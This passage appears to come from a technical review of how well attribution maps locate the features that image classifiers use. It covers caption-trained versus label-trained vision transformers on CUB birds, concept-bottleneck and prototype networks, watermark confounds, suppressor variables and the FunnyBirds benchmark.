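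The gradient-weighted maps were also inspired by the work of Chefer and colleagues, but Kibria and Lafond multiply each whole attention head by its average gradient instead of using a separate gradient for each attention weight. Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.5 on the bird and 0.5 on the sky, with gradients of 3 and −1. Chefer and colleagues' method scores the bird 1.5 and the sky 0, because it discards negative products. The average gradient is 1, so Kibria and Lafond's version scores both 0.5. Grad-CAM has the same weakness, since it applies one weight to a whole channel.

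The choice of attribution method can matter more than it did here. *CBM-Bench* (2026) took six networks that predict named features and ranked them by how much of their heat fell inside the annotated regions. On CUB, the rankings from three attribution methods had an average correlation of only 0.16. It is reassuring that the same kind of network does better on every measure under both of Kibria and Lafond's methods, but both methods are built from the same attention matrices, so they are likely to share errors.

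### Most of the heat is off the bird

All four background fractions are above one half, so even the caption networks' maps put most of their attribution outside the bird. The birds are small, though, so these fractions are less damning than they sound. *CBM-Bench* lists the average share of the photograph that each species fills, mostly between 9% and 16%, so a uniform map would have a background fraction of about 0.88. With gradient weighting, a pixel on the bird gets roughly 3.4 times as much attribution as a background pixel in the label networks, and 4.6 times in the caption networks.

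A uniform map is an easy baseline to beat, since even a fixed blob at the centre of every photograph came fairly close to CAM in Choe and colleagues' tests on CUB. If captions merely made the maps more central, all three location scores would probably improve. Kibria and Lafond report no scores for a centre blob, a uniform map or an untrained network. They also don't score the ImageNet network that both copies started from, so we can't tell whether caption training moved the heat onto the bird or label training moved it off. Label training could move it off if the background helps to identify the species, as water does for ducks.

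With plain rollout, most of the difference could also arise because the label networks' maps are slightly flatter. As a rough check, blending the caption networks' average scores with those of a uniform map in a ratio of 85 to 15 raises the background fraction from 0.564 to about 0.61 and lowers the keypoint ratio from 1.113 to about 1.107. These are close to the label networks' scores of 0.612 and 1.102. A map's flatness can depend on a single patch, because min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value. With gradient weighting, a blend that matches the label networks' background fraction explains only about a quarter of the gap in the keypoint ratio, so the caption networks' heat does seem to lie closer to the keypoints in that case.

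### Thousands of images, three training runs

Kibria and Lafond test the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two networks' scores on each image and checks whether one network tends to score higher. Across 8,646 pairs of scores, the p-values range from 10⁻³⁹ to less than 10⁻³⁰⁸. But these pairs come from only 2,882 images, each counted three times, once for each seed. The p-values are strong evidence that these six networks would differ in the same way on other bird photographs, but they provide little evidence about whether new networks trained on captions would differ from new networks trained on labels.

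Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting observations as independent when they are not. His example is a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a million observations. He recommends reducing each run to one number, comparing those numbers, and using at least ten seeds.

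By that standard, this study has three differences per measure. Even if all three favour captions, the signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.25, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. The pairing is also doubtful. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that one seed can have very different effects under two training methods, so sharing a seed doesn't remove the role of chance.

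The appendix on circle sizes covers one of the three seeds, which gives some idea of how much the results vary between seeds. In that seed, the caption network's lead in the gradient-weighted ratio was 0.081. The lead averaged 0.091 over all three seeds, so it averaged about 0.096 over the other two. The label network from that seed scored about 0.03 above the average of the other two label networks. The caption network's lead is about three times this difference, so it is probably not just luck, although the other two seeds could differ widely from each other. With plain rollout, the lead was 0.016 in that seed and averaged 0.009 in the others.

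Networks trained in the same way can produce systematically different maps. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays several times, changing only the seed or the order of the images. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a map. Their consistency score is 100% if the classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. The average was about 33%, so the classifier was right about 83% of the time. A signed-rank test on thousands of images might well find a statistically significant difference even between two such networks. Kibria and Lafond could check this by comparing their label networks with one another.

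Vision transformers can vary even more. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three seeds with the same training data sometimes produced three quite different patterns of patch-level explanation. Kibria and Lafond's networks probably vary less because they all start from the same ImageNet weights. But *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) notes that a comparison that reuses one pretrained network estimates a narrower quantity, in this case the effect of captions on this ViT-B/16 rather than on vision transformers in general.

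Too few seeds can lead to a wrong conclusion. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares two methods on gaze direction, measured in degrees. With three seeds, the confidence interval based on images excluded zero, but a test based on seeds was far from significant. With five seeds, even the image-based interval included zero. In another condition of the same study, the interval based on seeds was about six times as wide as the one based on images. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which also used three seeds, reports the spread instead of a pooled p-value. In that study, one training method did more harm than good in two seeds and more good than harm in the third.

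### A larger network and a set of pets

Kibria and Lafond repeated the bird experiment with ViT-L/16, a larger transformer, and the caption network again had the better location scores. With gradient weighting, its keypoint ratio was 1.270, compared with 1.204 for the label network, and its background fraction was 0.594, compared with 0.653. With plain rollout, its keypoint ratio was 1.069, compared with 1.046.

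The background fraction with plain rollout was almost the same for both networks, at 0.687 and 0.680, yet the p-value was 6 × 10⁻⁶⁷. The test used 2,882 pairs, one per image, so each network was apparently trained only once. A difference this small could easily disappear or reverse with another seed. The caption network was also 2.5 percentage points less accurate, so the two large networks are less well matched than the small ones.

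The second check used Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of 7,349 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. It has outlines of the animals but no keypoints for their parts, so it can't test the keypoint result. Over three seeds, the background fraction fell from 0.528 with labels to 0.479 with captions under gradient weighting, and from 0.422 to 0.376 under plain rollout.

The lack of background in the bird captions can't be the whole reason the caption networks' maps put less heat there. The pet captions, written by the captioning model BLIP-2, describe the surrounding scene as well as the animal, and the background fraction still fell. The difference in label training remains a possible cause, since the pet experiment used the same two-stage design.

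### Confidence under masking

The masking tests change the image, so they could provide evidence of what a network relies on, which the location scores can't. When Kibria and Lafond covered the highest-ranked patches first, the caption networks lost confidence faster than the label networks. With gradient weighting, the area under the confidence curve was 0.133 for the caption networks and 0.176 for the label networks. Kibria and Lafond see this as a sign that the caption networks' maps are more faithful.

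When Kibria and Lafond covered the lowest-ranked patches first, the caption networks also lost confidence faster than the label networks, with an area of 0.705 against 0.772. On the usual reading, the caption networks' maps are therefore less faithful. The paper describes this as a slight advantage for the label networks, but the difference is larger than in the first test. A simpler explanation for both results is that the caption networks may be more sensitive to missing patches anywhere in the image. The CutMix comparisons have the same problem.

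Kibria and Lafond divide the curves they plot by the probability for the intact image, so lower starting confidence can't explain why those curves fall faster. They don't say whether the areas in the table come from curves divided in the same way. They also don't report a curve for covering patches in random order, which would show directly whether the caption networks are more sensitive to masking.

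One can instead subtract the first area from the second, as *What Helps—and What Hurts* does. On birds, gradient weighting gives a difference of 0.595 for labels and 0.572 for captions, and plain rollout gives 0.662 and 0.624. By this measure, the label networks' maps are more faithful. On pets, the order reverses under gradient weighting, with 0.400 for labels and 0.445 for captions. Subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of robustness, so neither result is conclusive, but the bird experiment gives no good reason to call the caption networks' maps more faithful.

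Kibria and Lafond urge caution in interpreting their example maps because saliency methods are not causal, and say their conclusions rest mainly on the scores. But the keypoint ratio, the background fraction and the EMD all come from the same maps, so the warning applies to them too.

A more direct experiment would cover the circles around the keypoints and, separately, an equal area elsewhere on the bird. Comparing the two drops in confidence within each network would reduce the effect of that network's general sensitivity to masking. If captions make a network rely more on the annotated parts, the drop from covering the keypoints, relative to the drop from covering the other area, should be larger in the caption networks than in the label networks.

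## Concept and prototype networks: does the map fall on the named part?

An ordinary classifier can recognise a gull by its beak, its wing or both, so its map has no single correct place to highlight. Some networks allow a stricter check because they tie a score to a particular part. If an output means "red wing", the evidence for it should come from the wing, and CUB's keypoints show where the wing is.

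### Attributes first, species second

A concept bottleneck model predicts attributes that people can name, called concepts, and then predicts the species from those alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is a network that gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 for image x, and f is a small classifier, often a single linear layer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) sets out this design, which lets a user see which concepts led to a decision and correct any that are wrong. Developers can train g and f separately, train f on the finished predictions of g, or train both together. In joint training, errors in predicting the species also update g, which can push it to encode extra information about the species in the concept scores.

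The usual version of CUB for these networks keeps 112 of the 312 attributes and gives every photograph of a species the same labels, set by majority vote, so a bird whose legs are hidden still gets a label for leg colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these class-level labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. They also point out that a network could get every class-level label right by recognising the species and outputting that species' labels. High concept accuracy therefore does not show that a network used the part that the concept names.

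### Maps that cover the whole bird

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew maps for single concepts with Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. The paper prints only a few examples and gives no score, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Margeloiu and colleagues also acknowledged an objection to their result, that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for concept networks.

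In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured the distance from the highest point of each map to the keypoint. One of their methods was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The average distance with LRP was around 100 pixels, in images 299 pixels wide. For most parts, the distance was about a third greater with Integrated Gradients.

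Plain gradients gave distances similar to LRP's. Furby and colleagues don't compare any of these distances with chance. The centre of such an image is 114 pixels from a random pixel on average, and probably closer than that to most parts of a bird, since the birds tend to be near the middle. A map that always peaked at the centre might therefore have done as well as LRP.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the check into a benchmark. They cropped each photograph to the bird, drew a map for each concept and placed a 90-by-90-pixel box around the map's highest point. The concept trustworthiness score is the share of images in which the box contains the part the concept names, averaged over concepts. The original bottleneck design scored between 11.7% and 26.2% on eight network architectures.

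If the crops were 224 pixels wide, the usual size, a randomly placed box would contain a part near the centre about 16% of the time. The three vision transformers scored below that, and the best convolutional network was not far above it. But all these maps came from Grad-CAM++, so some of the failures may come from the attribution method.

### Is the attribution method at fault?

If LRP fails on birds because it can't locate evidence, it should also fail on simpler images. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* using images of three playing cards. The concepts were the cards, such as "four of clubs", and the final task was to name the poker hand.

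When the researchers dealt the cards at random, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. For a network trained to name the hand without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, close to the one third expected by chance. LRP can therefore find the right object when the network uses it.

The researchers then gave each type of hand a fixed set of cards, much as the class-level labels give each bird species a fixed set of attributes. Most maps now missed the right card, although the networks still correctly identified more than 99.9% of the cards. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn from the training images which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its map still fell on the right card.

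This makes the labels a more likely cause of the failures on birds than LRP. But cards are separate objects, and a method that can tell one card from another might still fail to separate a bird's wing from the back beside it.

Saralajew and colleagues avoided attribution methods altogether. They used BagNet-33, a convolutional network in which each cell of the final grid depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, compared with 196 by 196 in VGG-16. The score for concept i is

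sᵢ(x) = max over cells (u,v) of cos(zᵢ(u,v), pᵢ)

where zᵢ(u,v) is the list of features computed for that concept at the cell, pᵢ is a learned list of the same length, and cos is their cosine similarity. Because the score is a maximum, one cell produces it, and that cell's patch of the photograph is known exactly.

A patch counted as correct if its distance from the keypoint was within 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. With class-level labels, the patch was correct in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The network mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. With labels for individual photographs, the patch was correct in 59% of cases for the head, 46% for the body, 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

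The 80% is weaker evidence than it appears. A network that uses the head for almost every concept will get head concepts right by default, even if it is recognising the species rather than detecting the colour of the forehead.

BagNet-33 is an unusual network, and its results may not carry over to more common ones. With class-level labels, its concept accuracy was 90.4%, against 95.8% for ResNet-50 in the same set-up. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to name the species from the concept scores alone. It was right for 72% of photographs with ResNet-50's scores and 43% with BagNet-33's. The best classifier they trained on the annotators' own labels for each photograph reached 37.5%. Annotation errors lower that last figure, so it isn't a strict ceiling, but ResNet-50's wider view evidently brought a good deal of information about the species into its concept scores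 that the named attributes don't contain.

### Covering the named part

Altering the part in the image tests whether the network relies on it, which avoids the dispute about maps. In one example from Huang and colleagues, Grad-CAM placed the evidence for "grey forehead" on the underside of the bird. When they removed the bird's head from the photograph, the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. The prediction hardly depended on the forehead in this case, so the map was right not to highlight it.

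Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, did this for the whole dataset. They blacked out the area around a concept's own part, then the areas around unrelated parts, and measured the change in the concept's score. On CUB, the average change was 0.113 for the concept's own part and 0.107 for unrelated parts. These averages may include many concepts that the pictured bird lacks. The scores for those concepts probably start near zero and have little room to fall, but this should affect both figures alike.

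The same test gave 0.144 and 0.095 on COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The test can therefore detect a difference where one exists. Objects in a scene probably vary more independently than the attributes of a bird species, which would be consistent with the result for the cards.

Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts instead of blacking them out. They compared their BagNet-33 network with a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives the species classifier a list of numbers for each concept as well as its score. The table shows how far a concept's score fell. The last two columns are calculated by subtracting the differences they report. The two networks' scores are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

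| Network | Range of scores | Named part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random area blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

For CEM, the concept score changed by almost the same amount whether the blurred part was the named one or another. Blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the network did use the part, but the concept score hardly showed it. A user who relied on the scores to understand the decision would be misled.

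The BagNet-33 average obscures a difference between the head and other parts. Blurring the head lowered head-concept scores by 0.755, whereas blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. This agrees with the patch locations, which matters because the two measurements can fail in different ways.

### Training attention to follow keypoints

The network in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, from June 2026, has the link between concept and part built in. An unmodified DINOv3 turns each photograph into a grid of 32 by 32 patches. The network then computes an attention map for each of 12 parts, treating left and right wings, legs and eyes as one part each. The score of patch n for part p is

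S(p,n) = qₚ·kₙ / √d + log gₙ − ‖rₙ − μₚ‖² / (2σₚ²)

The first term compares the part's query with the patch's key, as in any transformer. The second suppresses the background, since gₙ is near 1 on the bird and near 0 elsewhere. The third favours patches whose position rₙ is close to μₚ, the usual position of the part, and σₚ sets how strongly. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Every wing attribute then gets patch information only through the wing's attention map.

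During training, an extra penalty pulls the average position of each attention map towards the part's keypoint. The network's developer scores the result with a pointing game, which counts a hit if the patch with the most attention lies within one patch of the keypoint. Choosing patches at random would score about 1%, because at most 9 of the 1,024 patches count as hits.

| Keypoints used in the penalty | Pointing game | Species accuracy |
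|---|---|---|
| All 5,394 training images | 70.4% | 88.9% |
| About 27 images | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| None | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| None, and no usual positions | 2.9% | 84.3% |
| Pseudo-keypoints | 10.8% | 85.0% |
| Pseudo-keypoints, stricter background filter | 21.4% | 86.7% |

Pseudo-keypoints are made by automatically grouping similar DINOv3 patches and using a few annotated images to match the groups to part names. Some groups corresponded to branches or fences. The third row also depends partly on keypoints, because the usual positions seem to start from keypoint averages.

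The 70.4% is a fair measure of how well the network finds parts in new photographs, since the test images supplied no keypoints for training. But it is circular as evidence of which parts the network would use without keypoint training, because the network was trained on keypoints and then scored against them. The penalty rewards attention at the wing whether or not the wing helps prediction. A keypoint detector such as Guo and Farrell's would pass the same test.

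The 8.0% is more informative about what concept labels alone teach, and it is low. A network that found the parts after training only on species labels would be more convincing. Huang and Li (2020) come closer to this in *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping*. Their network groups the image into regions using species labels and an assumption about how often each part appears, and they report a low error in locating bird parts.

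Even a map that always fell on the wing would not show what information the network uses there. The full penalty raised the pointing score from 8.0% to 70.4%, but species accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, and the paper's abstract gives that difference as less than a point. The average AUC for concept prediction, which is the chance that a photograph with an attribute scores higher than one without it, rose only from 0.733 to 0.757. If the attribute scores depended on information from the right part, moving the attention there should have helped much more.

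A likely reason is that DINOv3 mixes information between patches, as Aniraj and colleagues found for the wing and the head. The fixed link between concept and part stops a wing attribute from using the beak's attention map, but the attribute can still use information about the beak that DINOv3 has stored in the wing patches. Covering the beak before the photograph enters DINOv3 would show whether the scores for wing attributes change.

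### Prototypes that should return to the same part

A part-prototype network compares patches of a new photograph with examples learned in training. The first of these, ProtoPNet, appeared in 2019. Each species has a fixed number of prototypes, which are lists of numbers in the same format as a cell z of the last feature map. The activation of prototype j is its best match anywhere in the image:

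aⱼ(x) = max over cells z of Sim(z, pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the prototype and Sim measures similarity. A final layer adds up the activations with a weight for each species. To explain a decision, the software upsamples the grid of similarities and highlights the best match, so that a user can see that this bird's head looks like that one's.

A prototype has no name, so there is no right part for it to fall on, but it should at least return to the same part each time. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, the forerunner of the trustworthiness benchmark, proposed two scores for this. They place a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the highest point of the prototype's map and write oⱼ(x) for the list of 15 ones and zeros that records which keypoints are inside. Averaging this list over the test images of the prototype's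 species gives mⱼ. With M prototypes in all,

Consistency = (1/M) · (number of prototypes whose largest entry in mⱼ is at least 0.8)

Stability = (1/M) · Σⱼ (share of test images with oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ))

where ξ is random noise added to the pixels. A prototype is consistent if at least one part, such as the crown, is in its box in 80% of the photographs. It is stable on a photograph if noise leaves the whole list unchanged.

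The table gives the range over five convolutional architectures. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and TesNet trains them to be more distinct from one another.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
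| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

More than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes matched different parts in different images, which a few well-chosen pictures would not reveal. Huang and colleagues also conclude that consistency and accuracy go together. The table fits that conclusion, but their result for ProtoTree with a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of plants and animals does not. Its accuracy reached 82.2% while its consistency stayed at 16.4%. Better features can evidently raise accuracy without making the prototypes more consistent.

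Both scores have weaknesses. The keypoints cluster around the head, so a box there often contains several and has more chances of reaching 80% for one of them. A tail prototype depends on a single keypoint, so it can't pass if the tail is hidden in more than a fifth of the photographs. A map that peaked in the same place whatever the image would get a perfect stability score.

Later networks score higher on consistency. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports gains of 3.8 to 9.4 points over earlier work on four architectures. *Tell me why* (2025) calculates both scores on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with more precise part annotations than CUB's.

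These scores still assume that each cell of the last feature map describes the patch of the photograph at the same position. Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing which locations had similar features in an early layer and in the last one. Early layers keep spatial detail, so the two patterns should agree if the last feature map is still aligned with the photograph. In a ResNet-34 the agreement was only 12.4%, and training the layers to match raised it to 70.8%.

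In the 2024 trustworthiness benchmark, Huang and colleagues built a concept network on prototypes and drew its maps from the prototypes that mattered most for each concept. The basic version scored between 30.2% and 47.2% for accuracy on named parts across the eight architectures, and a version with three additional training goals scored between 42.4% and 70.5%.

None of the three training goals uses keypoints, but one pulls together the maps of concepts about the same part and pushes apart the maps of concepts about different parts. This is close to training on the test, since concepts that share a part also share a keypoint. Adding that goal raised the score on DenseNet-121 from 49.6% to 65.5%.

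A masking test in the same study provides better evidence. When Huang and colleagues blacked out the part each concept names, concept accuracy fell considerably more with the full version than with the basic one. The extra training therefore seems to have changed what the network uses, as well as where its maps peak.

### Which part separates two species?

A keypoint marks where the wing is, whether or not the wing helps to identify the bird. If two species have the same wings and differ only in throat colour, an average over keypoints scores a map that peaks at the wing as highly as one that peaks at the throat. To score the maps properly, one would need to know which part distinguishes the species.

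One way to estimate this is to watch people do the task. In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 25 people with no special knowledge of birds. Each person first studied one photograph of each of two similar species for as long as they liked. They then saw a new photograph for three seconds and decided which of the two species it showed. Five people viewed each photograph in CUB this way. To make a gaze map, the researchers drew a soft blob at each point where someone's gaze rested, weighted it by how long the gaze stayed there, and added up the blobs.

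One could combine these maps with the keypoints to estimate which part draws the most gaze for each pair of species. The estimate would be the part with the highest gaze value after averaging at each visible keypoint over the photographs of both species. One could then check that the two species' attribute labels differ at that part. If a network relies on the part, covering it should make the network confuse the two species more often.

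Rong and colleagues tested whether people looked at informative places. They used gaze maps to select the top 5% of pixels in each photograph, blanked out the rest, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. The network named the species correctly in 81% of test photographs treated the same way, compared with 85.6% for a network trained on whole photographs. When they selected pixels using the original network's attribution maps instead, accuracy was around 70%. They repeated this for larger shares of pixels and computed the area under the accuracy curve, which was 0.716 for gaze, 0.706 for Grad-CAM and 0.702 for Integrated Gradients.

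This shows that the places people looked at contain most of the information needed to name the species. It doesn't show that the original network's maps were wrong, because a new network had to learn from the remaining pixels. For one blackbird, people looked at its white wing feathers, while the network's maps highlighted its yellow head. Either may be enough to identify the bird, and a faithful map should show the one the network uses.

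The estimate has other limits. People chose between two species, whereas the network classifies birds into 200, and a part that distinguishes one pair may be useless for ruling out the other 198. The blobs are wide, so they may not separate an eye from the forehead above it. People may also look at a bird's head out of habit.

Rong and colleagues also expanded the training set with close-ups of where people looked, which raised accuracy from 85.6% to 88.0%. Close-ups chosen by Grad-CAM raised it to 87.7%, so most of the gain came from training on close-ups, and using human gaze instead of Grad-CAM to choose them added only 0.3 percentage points.

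## Experiments where the informative feature is known

With real birds, nobody knows for certain which parts separate two species. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a feature to photographs, such as a watermark that appears mostly on one class, or by drawing the birds on a computer. They then know which features are informative, meaning that they help to predict the class, but not whether a network relies on them. As *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network can classify every image correctly and still have learned a different rule from the one that produced the labels.

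### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps pick out informative features or merely conspicuous ones. They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a pale, translucent logo over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the photographs of each animal had the logo, so it carried no information about the class. The third version had no logos.

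They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five seeds. The table gives the AUC for telling dogs from cats, where guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No logos | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The confounded networks lost 13 points when the logo stopped predicting the class, so they had relied on it. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

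Clark and colleagues then drew maps for every test photograph with and without the logo. They used Integrated Gradients, its close relative Gradient SHAP, an older gradient method called deconvolution, and two variants of LRP. After taking absolute values, they computed the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = (mean attribution per pixel in the logo) / (mean attribution per pixel in the image)

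The RIW was around 2 when the logo was present and around 1 when it was absent, whichever version the network had trained on. If attribution followed information, the RIW should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. Instead, the logo received the most attribution in networks trained without it. The presence of the logo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%.

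That last figure is a share of the total variation, which includes the large effect of adding the logo. Training still explains only about 5% to 10% of the variation that remains once that effect is removed. Averaged over 1,440 test photographs, the RIW was higher for the confounded networks with every method, so a large enough sample can reveal the difference. But a single map would show a bright logo whether or not the network was confounded.

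Clark and colleagues argue that researchers have read too much into earlier watermark findings. In the best-known case, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a network that told horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. This became a standard example of a map revealing what a network had learned. But LRP also highlights a logo that carries no information, so the map was weak evidence that the network relied on the watermark. The network may well have done so, as the confounded networks relied on their logo, but showing this takes a test such as removing the watermark, or at least a comparison with a network for which it was uninformative.

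Much of the effect seems to come from pixel brightness. Images normally store white as 1 and black as 0. When Clark and colleagues reversed this encoding and retrained the networks, accuracy was about the same, but Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP gave the logo area less attribution when the logo was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the area more attribution when the logo was present.

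Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved a link between many attribution methods and gradient × input, which helps to explain the reversal. If the logo brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8 and the gradient stays the same, the pixel's gradient × input attribution doubles. Under the reversed code, the same change takes the pixel from 0.6 to 0.2 and cuts the attribution to a third.

The study covers one small architecture and omits Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which don't multiply by pixel values. It also varies how informative the logo is, rather than directly varying how much the networks rely on it. The networks trained without logos did worse on photographs with logos, so the logo must have changed their outputs. Some attribution to it was therefore correct, even though those networks had learned nothing about logos. Comparing a network's class scores for the two versions of each photograph would show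 how much attribution to the logo was warranted.

### Features that help without being informative

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, state the condition that they think maps should meet. A method has the statistical association property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the label:

feature j gets importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

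They argue that a method without this property can't reliably diagnose a model or its data. Many popular methods lack it, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and plain gradients, because they assign importance to suppressor variables. A suppressor is unrelated to the label but helps the model remove noise from a feature that is related to it.

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, and must predict the signal. The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise completely. Here are two cases with the same noise:

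| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output, x₁ − x₂ | Output with x₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

We learn nothing about the signal from knowing that x₂ is 3. Yet in the first case gradient × input gives 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, so x₂ receives 43% of the attribution by absolute value. A deletion test would support this map, because setting x₂ to zero ruins the prediction, and in the second case even gives the output the wrong sign.

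*XAI-TRIS* (2023) creates suppressors in images by smoothing the background noise, so that a pixel beside a shape shares noise with pixels inside it. Lighting could have a similar effect in photographs. If two species differ in how yellow their bellies are, a network could use the colour of a branch to correct for evening light. The branch would then help the network identify the bird, although both species perch on the same kinds of branch.

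One can reply that the map is right, because changing x₂ changes the output and the model therefore relies on x₂. On this view, the mistake is to infer that x₂ carries information about the label. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of attribution depends on its use. A bank customer may want to know which entries in an application affected the model's decision, while a biologist may want to know which genes are related to a disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an early paper on suppressors, also distinguishes influence on a model's decision from a statistical relation to the label.

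Haufe and colleagues counter that the effect on the output depends on how x₂ changes. Editing x₂ alone changes the output, but if the noise changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. Painting the branch yellow might therefore change the predicted species, while photographing the whole scene in yellower light would not. A developer who saw the branch highlighted and cropped out the backgrounds might make the network worse.

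The Pattern method leaves suppressors out of the map by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output equals the signal, so x₁ gets a positive score and x₂ gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this to non-linear models by fitting a simple model around each input and comparing its output with nearby training examples. In a toy problem with two signals and one suppressor, the extended method gave the suppressor almost no attribution, while plain gradients and two other common methods gave it a substantial amount.

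Such a map would look worse in a deletion test because it omits, by design, a feature the model relies on. Neither kind of map is enough to show that a training recipe makes a network use better features, since that requires both that the network relies on the feature and that the feature is informative about the class.

### FunnyBirds: removing a part and drawing the bird again

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured how much a network relies on individual parts, using birds they drew with 3D graphics software. Every bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail. The researchers designed between three and nine versions of each part, which gives 2,592 possible combinations, and picked 50 of these at random as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints.

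Because software draws each image, it can redraw the same scene without the beak. The new image shows whatever was behind the beak, so no grey square affects the network's output. A bird without a beak would still be unlike the training images if those showed only complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five random parts from each bird in half of the training images. They counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as equally correct.

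The measured importance of a part is the drop in the logit when that part disappears:

importance(p) = logit(complete bird) − logit(bird without p)

For attribution maps, each part's score is the sum of the values inside its outline, and these scores are compared with the measured importances by rank correlation. The average correlation was reported on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table shows it converted back to a correlation. RISE covers random areas of an image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image.

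| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.52 |

Even the best maps ranked the parts by importance only roughly correctly, though they were better at separating parts that mattered from parts that didn't. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16, keeping only the parts marked as important preserved the prediction in 97% of images, and removing those parts changed it in 93%.

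The same method can be far more accurate on one network than on another. Grad-CAM had the highest correlation on VGG-16 but trailed Integrated Gradients and RISE on ResNet-50, so a difference between the Grad-CAM maps of these two networks could easily come from the method. Accuracy varied much less between two training runs of one architecture. For the two gradient-based methods that Hesse and colleagues checked, the correlation changed by at most about 0.06. They didn't compare training recipes, which could affect the correlation more than seeds do.

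The explanations from ProtoPNet, the prototype network, tended to give more weight to parts that mattered less, with a correlation of −0.52 between weight and importance. About a quarter of the patches it matched in test images didn't touch any part of the bird.

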